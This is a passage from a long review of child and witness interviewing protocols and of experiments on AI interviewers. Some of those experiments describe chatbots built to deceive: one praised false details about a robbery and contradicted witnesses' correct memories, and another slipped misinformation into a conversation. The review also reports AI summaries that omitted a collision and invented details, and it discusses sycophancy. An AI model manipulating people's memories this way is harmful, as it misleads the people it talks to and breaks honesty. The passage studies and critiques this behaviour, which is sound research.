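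The interviewer next explains the ground rules and has the child practise them. First, the interviewer asks the child what the interviewer had for breakfast. The right answer is "I don't know", and if the child guesses, the interviewer explains why that was a guess. Then the interviewer suggests to a five-year-old boy, for example, that he is a two-year-old girl, and waits for him to object and give his real age. Many children will need this practice because they are used to adults who already know the answers. At the end of this stage, the child promises to tell the truth.

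The child then practises by describing a recent happy event, such as a birthday party, that the interviewer found out about beforehand. The interviewer asks for everything that happened from beginning to end, and keeps the story going by asking "And then what happened?" Next, the interviewer asks for everything that happened between two things the child has mentioned, perhaps the arrival of the cake and the end of the games. The interviewer also returns to single items, as in "Tell me more about the cake." Researchers call these cued invitations. They are specific without being suggestive, because they refer only to things the child has already mentioned.

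The interviewer then turns to the reason for the meeting, using ten prompts that become steadily more specific. In the first, the interviewer says that something may have happened to the child and asks to hear about it. In later ones, the interviewer mentions a conversation the child had with a teacher or doctor, or a bruise that somebody has seen. Only the last two prompts summarise the suspicion, and they leave out the suspect's name and most of the detail. As soon as the child makes an allegation, the interviewer drops the list and asks for the whole story, using the same open prompts the child practised with when describing the party.

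When open prompts stop producing new information, the interviewer asks who, where or when about things the child has already mentioned. The interviewer then uses a short break to write out any closed questions that still seem necessary and to consider whether an open one would do instead. After the break, the interviewer might ask a girl who has described being in the kitchen with someone, "Were other people there with you?" If she says yes, the interviewer invites her to tell everything about it. Closed questions can still contaminate her answers, but most of her account is already on the recording.

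Before finishing, the interviewer asks who else knows and how those people reacted. The answers can reveal whether a parent or teacher asked leading questions weeks earlier. The interviewer then ends the conversation on a neutral topic, such as what the child will do next.

The revised script has interviewers show a lot of warmth, which can turn into confirmatory feedback. The usual safeguard is to make the warmth non-contingent, so that the child gets the same kindness whatever they say. Thanking a boy for describing his football team meets that standard. Some of the later lines are harder to defend. If a child hasn't alleged anything but there is independent evidence for the suspicion, the interviewer may say that people are worried about them, or "It's your choice if you want to tell me". These lines are kind to a frightened child who has something to tell, but a child with nothing to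 tell may notice that the interviewer keeps asking and assume that "nothing happened" was the wrong answer. The script allows the interviewer to stop without an allegation, which limits the pressure.

### What studies of real cases can measure

Several studies have found that more children disclose abuse under the revised protocol than under the original. This is an improvement if the disclosures are true, but researchers usually can't know whether they are. So they measure what they can observe, such as the kinds of questions interviewers ask, how much relevant detail children give and what happens to the case afterwards.

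In 2007, Michael Lamb, one of the protocol's developers, and his colleagues reviewed the field studies and concluded that interviewers who follow the protocol ask more open questions and fewer closed or suggestive ones. The inference that the protocol also makes testimony more accurate depends on laboratory studies, in which answers to open questions are more accurate. This is reasonable, but it assumes that findings about accounts of a staged school visit also apply to accounts of abuse.

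Johnson, Grung and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations*, studied interviews with children aged two to six from across Norway. Cued invitations brought out information relevant to the investigation 83% of the time, and broad requests for an account did so nearly 70% of the time. The second figure is less certain because only 43 of the 1,065 invitations were broad requests. Interviewers might think closed questions are unavoidable with children this young, but the children evidently could give relevant information when asked openly. The figures don't measure how much of that information was accurate.

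The main evidence on case outcomes is a 2008 study by Margaret-Ellen Pipe and colleagues, described in detail by CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that rates programmes. Eleven police officers in Salt Lake City adopted the protocol, and the study compared 551 cases from before the change with 729 from after it. Prosecutors filed charges in 40.7% of the earlier cases and 52.0% of the later ones. Among the cases that went to trial, 7 of the 13 earlier ones and 16 of the 17 later ones ended in conviction.

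Charges could have risen because true accounts became clearer and more complete, or because accounts became more convincing whether or not they were true. The change in questioning makes the first explanation more likely, but the rise in charges alone isn't enough to establish it. Cases were not assigned at random, so other changes in Salt Lake City between 1994 and 2000 may have contributed. Researchers also trained the 11 officers extensively, so the study tested the protocol and the training together.

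The Cognitive Interview has gone through a similar test with real crimes. Geiselman and Fisher (1988), in *Evaluation and Field Implementation of the Cognitive Interview*, reported that it had drawn out about 25 to 35% more information than standard police interviews in earlier tests. *Field Test of the Cognitive Interview* (Fisher, Geiselman and Amador, 1989) studied seven experienced detectives in the Miami area interviewing actual victims and witnesses. Detectives with the training got nearly 50% more information, according to *Cognitive Interview Technique*, a page on the student site Simply Psychology, which also gives an accuracy of over 90%. There was no film to check against, so that figure can only mean that other evidence, such as other people's accounts, agreed with what the witnesses said. Such agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two witnesses who had talked to each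 other could make the same mistake.

### Police standards and blind line-ups

The other main standards are frameworks more than scripts. Police in England and Wales adopted the PEACE model in the early 1990s, after a series of false confessions. In a Home Office study from about the same time, John Baldwin examined more than 600 recorded interviews with suspects and found that officers routinely looked for confirmation of what they already assumed. PEACE stands for planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. Its aim is to find out what happened, whether or not the suspect confesses. During the account stage, officers first let the suspect talk, then clarify what they said, and only then challenge it with other evidence, so the suspect gives an account before that evidence can shape it.

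Achieving Best Evidence is the Ministry of Justice's guidance for interviewing victims and witnesses, including children, in England and Wales. It follows much the same principles as the NICHD protocol, with rapport first, then a free account, then questions that start open and become narrower. It gives interviewers more freedom over the wording, which suits skilled interviewers but does less to prevent bad habits.

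A group of experts led by Juan Méndez, a former United Nations special rapporteur on torture, wrote the Méndez Principles (2021) as an alternative to coercive interrogation anywhere in the world. The principles combine rapport and open-minded questioning with legal safeguards, such as access to a lawyer, and include training and accountability as part of the method. They are not a treaty, and they are too general to test the way Geiselman and colleagues tested the Cognitive Interview.

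Line-ups need their own rules because a line-up is, in effect, a closed question in which the witness chooses one of a few faces or none. An officer who knows which face is the suspect's can unintentionally give it away, for example by pausing at that photograph or asking the witness to take another look. The line-up should therefore be blind, meaning that the officer running it doesn't know who the suspect is. If a small police station has no such officer to spare, the investigator can put each photograph in a separate folder and shuffle the folders, so that only the witness can see which face they are looking at.

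The officer also immediately records the witness's confidence, in the witness's own words, so that later praise can't inflate it. Neither rule protects an innocent suspect who looks like the culprit.

Keeping a questioner blind over several interviews is also hard. In the Cognitive Interview experiments, Geiselman and colleagues told the interviewers only the title of the crime, such as "bank robbery", but each interviewer saw several witnesses. In the standard interviews, the first witness to a crime recalled an average of 32.75 correct details, while the second and third recalled 37.5. The interviewers may have learned from the first witness what to ask the next one about, or they may just have warmed up. In the Cognitive Interview, the figures were 39.2, 40.6 and 40.4, a smaller rise. These averages come from only nine sets of three interviews, but an interviewer who starts out blind could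 plausibly form a theory of the crime from the first witnesses.

An open interview seems to be fairly safe to repeat, unlike a test of a witness's memory for a suspect's face. In *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013) gave people two Cognitive Interviews about a film. People recalled more and made more errors the second time, but the proportion of their answers that were correct stayed about the same. This finding is relevant to the NICHD protocol, which allows a second or third meeting with a child who isn't ready to talk.

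### Why interviewers don't follow the rules

Nearly all these protocols share the same basics, which are easy to learn. Yet CrimeSolutions notes that training often improves what interviewers know without meaningfully changing how they interview. The Norwegian interviewers typically gave a child one open invitation and then moved on to directive, closed and suggestive questions, even though the invitations were working. Staff at Safe Home, the Dutch service that receives reports of child abuse, weren't using any well-supported interview method, according to *Beliefs About Children's Memory and Child Investigative Interviewing Practices*. Some used drawings of human figures, which raise the risk of false reports.

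Part of the explanation may be that interviewers rarely find out when they have made a mistake. A leading question gets a quick, clear answer, which feels like progress, and if the answer is false, the interviewer may never find out. An open question to a shy five-year-old can produce a long silence, which feels like failure. Interviewers can therefore learn from experience to prefer leading questions, unless somebody goes through the transcript with them.

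Trained interviewers also tend to slip back once that feedback stops, so the NICHD training includes continued support and comments on real interviews after the course. Even researchers don't rely on a course alone. In *Narrative skill and testimonial accuracy in typically developing children*, three research assistants took a two-day workshop before interviewing schoolchildren about a recent event. A second assistant sat in on every interview, and the whole team reviewed videotapes and transcripts and had refresher training during the study. Few police forces could provide this much support for every interview.

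Poor interviewing has causes other than lack of skill. In the first Cognitive Interview experiment, the interviewers, including those using their ordinary methods, asked only one clearly leading question in 89 interviews. They knew researchers were recording them, and they had no case to close. Milne and May (2026), who study police interviewing, attribute the gap between guidance and practice partly to time pressure, police culture, and police forces' preference for generalists over specialists. A national evaluation by Milne and Colin Clarke had found significant deficits in interviewing in England and Wales in 2001, years after the PEACE training began.

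Geiselman and colleagues' interviewers learned the Cognitive Interview from a two-page description and a discussion of 15 to 20 minutes, but they mostly learned to read four instructions aloud. They didn't have to change how they asked their own questions. The NICHD protocol also closely scripts the opening, the practice and the ten prompts. After a child makes an allegation, interviewers have model questions but must decide what to ask next while listening to the answer, which is when they can most easily fall back on old habits.

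## Experiments in which AI misleads a witness

A developer can build an AI interviewer that breaks the protocols' rules in every interview, as Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) deliberately did in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. Their chatbot asked leading questions about a robbery and praised wrong answers. The people it interviewed formed about three times as many false memories as people who had no interview. This is good evidence that a chatbot can mislead a witness, but much weaker evidence that it does so more effectively than a human would.

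### A robbery and a police chatbot

Chan and colleagues recruited 200 people online and showed them a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a supermarket. Participants then played a short game of Pac-Man before being randomly assigned to one of four groups of 50. The control group had no interview. The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes/no questions about the robbery. The other two groups got the same questions from what the researchers told them was an AI police chatbot. One group had a scripted chatbot, which moved on after each answer without comment. The other had a generative chatbot, which used the language model GPT-4 to reply to each answer.

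Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Another asked whether a customer got down on the ground when threatened by "the robber with the tattoo", although none of the robbers had one. The other three presupposed a knife, a backpack for the cash and a brown hoodie. These questions work like Loftus's question about the barn, because someone trying to remember a camera may not stop to object to the car.

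The generative chatbot asked questions and was also instructed to assess each answer in up to 60 words. When a person accepted a false detail, it was to call the answer "in line with the evidence" or something similar, and it usually added some supporting detail. When a person contradicted the false detail, it was to say that the answer didn't fit the evidence, or was "not consistent with what most people said". It was also instructed to confirm correct answers, which probably made it look well informed.

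One person answered yes to the question about the camera. The chatbot replied that this was correct, that the camera had probably captured the robbers' vehicle, and that the person's attention to detail was "commendable". Another person wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match the records, that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, and that only a few people had noticed it. In the memory test afterwards, this person reported seeing a tattoo.

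After another short break, everyone took a memory test of 25 direct questions, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?", and answered each on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five of the questions were about the false details, and the researchers counted any answer above 4 to those five as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 people took the same test again.

| Group | False memories out of five, same day | False memories out of five, a week later |
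|---|---|---|
| Control (no interview) | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) |
| Survey | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) |

The 36.4% is the share of false details that people accepted (an average of 1.82 out of five), although the paper sometimes calls it the share of users who were misled. An average of 1.82 could arise if most people accepted one or two false details, or if about a third accepted all five and the rest accepted none. The scores varied far too little for the second pattern, so the chatbot must have misled many more than a third of people about at least one detail. Still, people did not accept the other 63.6% of the false details, despite the pressure.

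### What happened over the week

False memories didn't fade among people interviewed by the generative chatbot. They had 3.4 times as many as the control group at first but only 1.8 times as many later, because the control group's false memories nearly doubled. Nobody had interviewed the control group, so its members had encountered the car and the tattoo only in the first memory test, which asked whether they had seen them. Loftus found in 1975 that even direct questions like these increase false reports a week later, so the first test may well have contaminated the second. Ordinary forgetting probably contributed too, since someone who no longer remembers how the robbers arrived has less reason to rule out a car.

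After a week, the only statistically significant difference was between the generative chatbot group and the group with no interview. Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots are unusually stable, because the number of them barely changed in both chatbot groups while it rose in the other two. But people in the generative group may have already accepted, on the first day, most of what they were ever going to accept. The survey group had reached 29.2% that day, the same rate Loftus found a week after her presupposing questions. So an ordinary survey produced most of the effect, and the generative chatbot's replies added less than eight percentage points.

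The generative chatbot produced an average of 0.48 more false memories than the scripted one on the first day and 0.42 more a week later, so the difference hardly changed. With fewer than 50 people in each group, a difference of that size can easily be statistically significant in one test and not in another, so the lack of significance after a week doesn't mean that the effect of the replies wore off.

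The paper also reports that the generative chatbot roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories when tested the same day, from an average of 0.48 in the control group to 1.02. Each false memory scored between 1 and 3 for confidence, depending on how far above the midpoint the person's answer was. An average below 1 is therefore only possible if people without false memories count as zeros. This means part of the rise comes from more people having a false memory, and it's unclear how much surer they were. The chatbot's praise doesn't seem to have made people surer of their correct memories, for which confidence was about the same in all four groups.

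### Feedback or the machine?

The survey and the scripted chatbot asked the same questions, and neither commented on the answers. If people were especially open to suggestion from an AI system, the scripted chatbot should have misled them more than the survey, particularly as they thought they were talking to the police. It produced slightly more false memories on the first day (1.34 against 1.08), but chance could easily explain the difference. The generative chatbot, which commented on the answers, produced significantly more false memories than either. The researchers had registered their predictions about the generative chatbot before running the experiment, which makes it less likely that this result was due to chance.

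The extra harm seems to come mostly from the chatbot's replies, which used techniques much like those interviewers used on witnesses long before chatbots existed. The replies combined the confirmation tested by Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues, the criticism used in the Gudjonsson scale, and claims about what others had said, like those the McMartin interviewers made. The chatbot's reply about the camera also mentioned the car twice more, so the person encountered the false detail three times, compared with once in the survey group.

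The experiment combined all of these, so nobody can say which of them did the damage. Confirmation and contradiction may also work on different people. Someone who has already said yes to the car needs only encouragement, while someone who doubts the tattoo has to be talked out of a correct memory. The paper partly attributes the effect to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they already believe. Sycophancy could explain the encouragement in a real interview, but a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with the person who doubted the tattoo. The chatbot in the experiment contradicted that person because the researchers had told it to.

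The groups are also too small to rule out some effect of the machine itself. Based on the paper's standard errors, the scripted chatbot could plausibly produce anywhere from about 0.2 fewer false memories than the survey to 0.7 more. The effect of adding replies is about as uncertain, ranging from almost nothing to about one false memory in five. The best reading of these figures is that the replies account for most of the effect, but a larger experiment could overturn it.

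The important missing condition is a human interviewer. A person would need to use the same chat window, ask the same 25 questions and give the same replies to the same answers. If people accepted as many false details from the human, AI would matter mainly because it's cheap enough to question everybody. If they accepted fewer, something about AI would be making things worse, perhaps the impression that it has seen all the records. They could also accept more, since contradicting a detective may be harder than contradicting a text box. Testing a plain form that printed "in line with the evidence" after each answer would also show whether misleading feedback needs a language model.

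Chan and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some indication of how the comparison with a human would turn out. Huang, Cheng and Rajaram (2023) had a social robot give people wrong information before a memory test. The robot influenced them about as much as a human did, and 77% of the false words it supplied appeared in their answers as errors. But the words were emotionally neutral, unlike a robbery, and the robot didn't praise or correct anyone.

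In the robbery experiment, people who rated the AI as more trustworthy weren't significantly more likely to form false memories, which is a little surprising if deference to AI was the main cause. The researchers also looked at more than a dozen other traits. People with more interest in crime investigations were more easily misled, as were people with more experience of AI and people with less experience of chatbots. The last two findings are odd together, because people with more experience of AI presumably tend to have more experience of chatbots too, and they should be replicated before anyone relies on them. The researchers had predicted that age, gender and education would matter, but none of them made a significant difference.

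### Conversations and summaries

Since the control group had no interview at all, the experiment also can't separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of being misled by one. Several of the same researchers included the honest chatbot needed for that comparison in their next chatbot study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025). Here the chatbot discussed an article with people who had just read it, whereas the earlier one had posed as a police interviewer. The misleading version slipped a few false statements into the conversation.

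The 180 participants were divided into five groups. After reading an article, one group did nothing more, one read an honest summary, one read a misleading summary, one discussed the article with an honest chatbot and one discussed it with a misleading chatbot. The three articles were about a shoplifting case in Britain, the funding of drug development and Thai politics after the 2023 election. Everyone then answered 15 questions, five of which concerned the false information.

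The misleading chatbot had the strongest effect, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. People who talked to it had more false memories and remembered less of the correct information. According to an online account of the experiment, their rate of false memories was nearly three times that of people who only read the articles. The misleading summary did not do significantly more harm than no summary.

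A conversation with a chatbot differs from a written summary in several ways at once. People have to write something themselves, they may spend longer on it, and the chatbot can repeat a false statement. These differences make it hard to conclude that conversation itself is more dangerous than text, though the MIT Media Lab, where the research took place, presents the result in much that way. A fairer comparison would show the summary's readers the same false statements the same number of times and give them a task that uses those statements. Each group also had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the misleading summary.

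These people also read a text rather than witnessing an event, and then discussed it or read more text about it, which makes the two sources easy to confuse. Someone who saw a robbery on video and read about a car in a chat window at least has images from one source and words from the other. People in the misleading chatbot group were also the least confident in their answers, according to Hedrih. Perhaps some of them noticed that the article and the chatbot disagreed but couldn't say which was right. That would fit with the fact that nobody praised them for their mistakes, as the police chatbot had done with its witnesses.

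AI can mislead people without words. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested 200 people with images and videos that AI had altered. Videos that AI had generated from already edited images had the strongest effect, roughly doubling false recollections compared with unedited pictures. Participants had no interviewer to please and were asked no leading questions, so compliance during questioning can't explain the result, though they may still have trusted the altered pictures more than their own memories.

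### Summaries that left out the collision

In the studies above, researchers chose the false information. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, began by asking which mistakes AI systems make when nobody wants them to. They used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The main difference is that one clip shows a stop sign and the other a yield sign. They modelled the scene on the slides that Loftus, Miller and Burns showed their students in 1978.

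The researchers gave each clip five times to ChatGPT-5.5 and five times to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words without speculation. Of the 20 summaries, 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a detailed account of the paper, says that every summary contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details. The researchers found that 65% of the summaries contained critical inaccuracies and 60% contained invented material, including extra pedestrians and vehicles. One summary stated that the pedestrian never entered the road.

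The prompt may have caused some of the invented details. Three hundred words is a lot for a clip in which one thing happens, and a system that has to fill the space is likely to pad. The length doesn't explain the omission of the collision, for which there was plenty of room. The researchers acknowledge that two clips, two models and one prompt can't establish an error rate for AI summaries in general.

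In the memory experiment, people watched one of the clips and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary. They then answered 12 two-option questions, including whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) gives the number of participants as 331. According to SmarterArticles, 331 people completed both sessions, and 328 remained after the researchers removed those who had failed attention checks.

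Among people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants still remembered some of the clip, since 96.6% correctly recalled whether it was day or night.

The researchers made the misleading summaries by taking AI-written summaries, removing the sentences about details that differed between the clips, and inserting AI-written sentences that described the other clip. SmarterArticles is only partly right to argue that this editing matters less than it seems, on the grounds that the first half of the study shows that errors of this kind are routine. The models' most striking error was an omission, while the experiment tested a substitution. A summary that leaves out the collision gives readers nothing false to remember in its place, and it would make few people forget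 that they had watched a car hit someone.

An omission from an AI system's summary could affect a later interview even if the witness's memory is intact. Suppose the system summarises a red-teaming session and leaves out a street address that the chatbot printed. The tester may remember the address, but an interviewer who works from the summary will have no reason to ask about it, and a tester who is only answering questions might not mention it, which would leave the report incomplete.

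It's also unclear whether the misleading summaries damaged anyone's memory of the sign. McCloskey and Zaragoza's argument about the hammer and the screwdriver applies here. Suppose that, of every 100 people, 28 still remember the sign when they take the test, 39 don't remember it and go by the summary, and 33 don't remember it and guess. After an accurate summary, about 84 would be right: the 28, the 39 and half of those who guess. After a misleading summary, about 45 would be right: the 28 and half of those who guess. These are almost exactly the published figures, even though the misleading summary damaged nobody's memory in this example.

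It is plausible that only 28 in 100 would remember the sign, since students in the 1978 study who got no hint were guessing within two days. A group that read no summary would help test the example. If the example is right, about 64% of that group should choose the correct sign (the 28, plus half of the other 72). If they scored much higher, the misleading summary must have led people to abandon memories they still had. Either way, the 39-point gap between the two groups exaggerates the harm, as the gap in the 1978 study did.

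### Naming the author

Sim and colleagues also told some readers that an AI system had written the summary and others that a person had. Neuroscience News reports that this made no difference to how many people went along with the wrong sign, and neither did people's trust in AI or their familiarity with it. The robbery experiment had no human comparison, and this is the closest any of these studies comes to one, since the text was the same and only the supposed author changed. The result suggests that people treat a machine's account much like a person's, at least when they are reading.

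Labeling a text as AI-written is a very weak warning, because readers must still work out for themselves that the text might be wrong. This qualifies the conclusion in Neuroscience News that knowing about the AI offered "zero cognitive defense". In earlier experiments, outright warnings protected people better, as did attributing the questions to one driver's lawyer. Readers evidently didn't regard AI with the same suspicion as the lawyer, but they might if the label said that 19 out of 20 such summaries had missed a collision.

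The result is a concern for organisations that rely on people to catch AI's mistakes. Police officers in several American states already file reports that software has drafted from body-camera audio. An officer who reads the draft before writing anything down may check it against a memory that the draft has just influenced. Officers have some advantages over the participants, who had only watched a short animation. Officers were at the scene, know that correcting the draft is their job, and may be able to replay the recording. How much these advantages help would depend on whether officers check the draft against the recording or just read it and find that it sounds right.

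The same problem can arise in an interview about an AI system. An interviewer might open with "Last time, you found that the chatbot revealed a customer's address." The tester reads this summary before the first question. If it is wrong about whose address it was, the tester is in much the same position as the people who read about the wrong sign.

### How far the results can be compared

| Study | What people saw | Where the false detail came from | Delay before they met it | Main result |
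|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Video of a robbery | Leading questions, with a chatbot instructed to support them | Minutes | 36% of false details accepted, against 22% after a survey and 11% with no interview |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | An article | A chatbot set up to slip in false statements | Soon after reading | Nearly three times as many false memories as with no chatbot |
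| Sim and colleagues | Animated collision | Researchers' edits to an AI summary | 24 to 48 hours | 45% chose the right sign, against 84% after an accurate summary |

The two tests measure different things, so the summary may not be more harmful than the police chatbot, although it looks that way. In the summary experiment, people who had forgotten the road sign still had to choose one of two answers. In the chatbot experiment, people who had forgotten how the robbers arrived could choose the middle of the scale, which didn't count as a false memory. The police chatbot's results were also compared with those of people who got no help, while the misleading summary's were compared with those of people who had just read the right answer.

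The timing also made the summary more likely to mislead. People had a day or two to forget the sign, then read about the wrong one shortly before the test. Loftus, Miller and Burns had found this timing particularly harmful. It is also realistic, because witnesses and testers often give their accounts days later with a document in front of them. In the robbery experiment, the misleading questions came minutes after the video, when people's memories were near their best. The police chatbot might well have done more harm if it had questioned people two days later.

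GPT-4, which ran the police chatbot, and GPT-4o, which ran the one that discussed articles, are long out of date, but this matters less than one might expect. The experiments measured how people reacted to misleading sentences, and people won't have changed much since. The models only had to write those sentences on request, which they could already do. A newer model might write more convincing replies or be more likely to refuse the task, and either would change the size of the effect. The error rates for the 20 summaries could go out of date quickly, because that test measured the model's own performance.

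The three studies also differ in what they imply about intent. Someone would have to deliberately build a police chatbot that tells witnesses they are wrong about a tattoo, and few developers who are collecting feedback would want one, but a summary can be inaccurate without anyone intending it. Multiplying the 65% of summaries with critical inaccuracies by the 39-point drop in accuracy would not give the risk to a typical reader. The 65% covers all sorts of mistakes about a clip that the models handled badly, while the 39 points come from a single detail, the road sign, which the researchers deliberately swapped.

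## How AI interviewers question people when not told to mislead

The police chatbot in the robbery experiment misled people because researchers had instructed it to. Developers normally instruct AI interviewers not to mislead, sometimes as bluntly as "Do not ever ask leading questions." One chatbot with a fixed script did about as well as people who asked similar questions in person. Models that write their own questions have got mostly accurate accounts from cooperative witnesses, but they tend to ask too many closed questions and stop too soon. It is less clear how often they ask leading questions, because researchers have mostly counted open and closed questions, and either kind can be leading.

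### ChatGPT's questions for children

In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed 78 children aged six to eight a short video of a man and a child playing a game. The game involved photography and some physical contact, such as the man helping the child with the camera, so a careless interview could have made it sound like abuse.

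ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the questions for 40 of the children but never spoke to them. An assistant on a video call typed in each answer and read the next question aloud. Untrained university students, who hadn't seen the video, interviewed the other 38 children over the same video service. Afterwards the researchers asked the children in the ChatGPT group where the questions had come from, and 22 of the 36 with usable answers thought a person had written them. The experiment therefore tested ChatGPT's wording and can't show how children would behave with a machine.

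Both kinds of interviewer worked from nearly identical instructions. These warned that children often answer leading questions inaccurately and told interviewers to try to "always use open questions", but neither kind came close to doing so.

| Type of question | Example | ChatGPT (435 questions) | Students (872 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "Tell me about his hat" | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Directive (who, what, when, how) | "What did they photograph?" | 29.0% | 21.4% |
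| Closed | "Did he wear a hat?" | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Too long | Several questions at once | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Repeated | Much the same question again | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Unrelated | "How's your relationship with your mom?" | 0.5% | 9.3% |

ChatGPT's 0.2% comes from a single question. Sun and colleagues count open and directive questions together as "recommended", and the two kinds of interviewer scored about the same on that measure. They conclude that ChatGPT was competent at following best practice. That seems generous, since it asked closed questions nearly two-thirds of the time even though it had been told to ask open ones. But it kept to the subject and rarely repeated itself, which matters with young children.

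ChatGPT asked about 11 questions per child and the students about 23, but the children gave a similar number of different correct details in each group (8.5 with ChatGPT and 7.5 with the students), roughly a tenth of what the videos contained. They gave about 40% fewer false details with ChatGPT (an average of 2.05 against 3.45 in the paper's text, and 1.73 against 2.84 in a table). The number of false details per question didn't differ significantly, so most of that drop probably comes from ChatGPT asking half as many questions, and students who had stopped after 11 might have done just as well.

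The slower pace may also have helped. Children waited an average of 8.6 seconds for ChatGPT's next question and 3.5 seconds for a student interviewer's, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the longer pause gave the children time to think. Human interviewers could also pause longer between questions.

These figures don't measure how often the interviewers asked leading questions. The researchers' six categories don't separate "Did he wear a hat?" from "Did he touch the girl?" Both are closed questions, but the second could plant a far more serious idea. The researchers had also told every interviewer, in the instructions, that the game might have involved photographs. An interviewer who asked about photographs before the child mentioned them would have been leading the child with a true detail, and the child's "yes" would have counted as correct.

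Untrained students are also a weak comparison group. Sun and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that abused children often first tell a teacher or another adult with no training in interviewing. That may make the comparison relevant to schools, but a police force would want to know how the model compares with its own specialists. The children had also just watched something harmless and were happy to talk about it, so the experiment left out most of what makes interviews about abuse difficult.

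### Against trained interviewers

Many of the same researchers then tried a stronger comparison. *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with clinical psychologists, police officers and students. In the first experiment, they all interviewed simulated children, on-screen characters whose replies came from a program that followed rules based on research about how real children respond to each type of question.

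GPT-4 was instructed not to ask leading questions. Over 16 interviews, only 33% of its questions were of a recommended type, compared with 71% for professionals who had practised on the simulated children and received feedback, and 44% for those who hadn't. GPT-4 drew out an average of 1.6 of the nine true details each child could reveal, while the professionals with practice drew out 5.4.

The main problem was that GPT-4 went along with the simulated children when they changed the subject, as reluctant children do. When one child mentioned the film *Madagascar*, the interview turned to penguins. When another said they liked McDonald's, GPT-4 asked whether the child had ever been there with the teacher, and the child replied, "Big hamburgers." GPT-4 then asked who the child had been with "when you ate that hamburger", although the child hadn't mentioned eating one. This question has the same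 form as Loftus's question about the barn, though nobody planned it.

GPT-4 produced few false details, an average of 0.4 per interview against 0.9 for the professionals with practice. This may only be because it spent so long talking about penguins and hamburgers that it seldom reached the suspected abuse. A program also decided when a simulated child said something false, so the number reflects the program's rules and not errors of memory. The comparison of question types has a problem too, because software classified GPT-4's questions while people classified everyone else's. In a check, the two methods agreed on about three-quarters of questions.

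GPT-4 did far better in the second experiment, where it only had to read an excerpt from a real interview and write the next question. The researchers first gave it the same instructions as the human participants. About 10% of its questions were invitations, such as "Tell me more about the stories", and 33% offered a yes/no choice. When they rewrote the instructions with less explanation of question types and more examples, invitations rose to 68% and yes/no questions fell to 4%. Among 60 psychologists, 5% of questions were invitations and 31% offered a yes/no choice.

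The AI models' advantage over the psychologists is less meaningful than it looks, because the psychologists were online participants with a background in psychology, not trained interviewers, and only the models got the rewritten instructions. The experiment does show how much a prompt can change the same model. The share of yes/no questions asked by Llama-2, an older model that anyone can download, fell from 74% to 5% when its prompt changed.

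Järvilehto and colleagues left suggestive questions out of this second count because recognising them often requires knowing what came before. For example, "Tell me about the bruise" is a good invitation if the child has mentioned a bruise, but a leading question if only the case file mentions it. A count of invitations would record it as a success in both cases.

*Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), a follow-up that returned to real children, reports two experiments in which the model controlled different parts of the interview. In the first, either a model or a person wrote the opening questions that build rapport, and every child then got the same questions about a staged event. Children given the model's rapport questions talked more, gave more detailed answers, and later recalled the event more accurately. Children liked both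 kinds of interviewer equally.

The second experiment instead compared the model with trained people. Every child got the same rapport-building, and the interviewers wrote the questions about the event. The model asked fewer questions than the trained people did and used fewer open prompts. Per question, it brought out more correct details but also more errors about central parts of the event. Such errors are worse than a wrong hat colour because an investigation could depend on them.

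Whether a person or an on-screen avatar questioned the child made no significant difference in either experiment. A thesis, *Avatars in child investigative interviews*, likewise found no significant differences in children's recall or suggestibility between avatars and a human interviewer. These results fit the robbery experiment, in which the chatbot's replies seemed to do more harm than the fact that it was a chatbot. They also suggest that a model could safely take over the warm-up before it takes over the main questions, as long as its friendliness doesn't depend on what the child says.

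### Chatbots that follow a script

With adult witnesses, researchers have avoided bad improvised questions by writing the questions in advance. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, showed 90 adults a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, 30 of them described it to an interviewer in person and 30 typed their answers to the ChatCharlie chatbot. The other 30 did neither. A week later, a human interviewer questioned all 90 using the same protocol.

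The chatbot ChatCharlie uses a script that draws on guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, on taking a quick first account at the scene. The script combines ground rules and open invitations with some closed questions. In their first accounts, people gave about as many correct details to ChatCharlie (37.0) as to the human interviewer (39.5), with no significant difference in errors.

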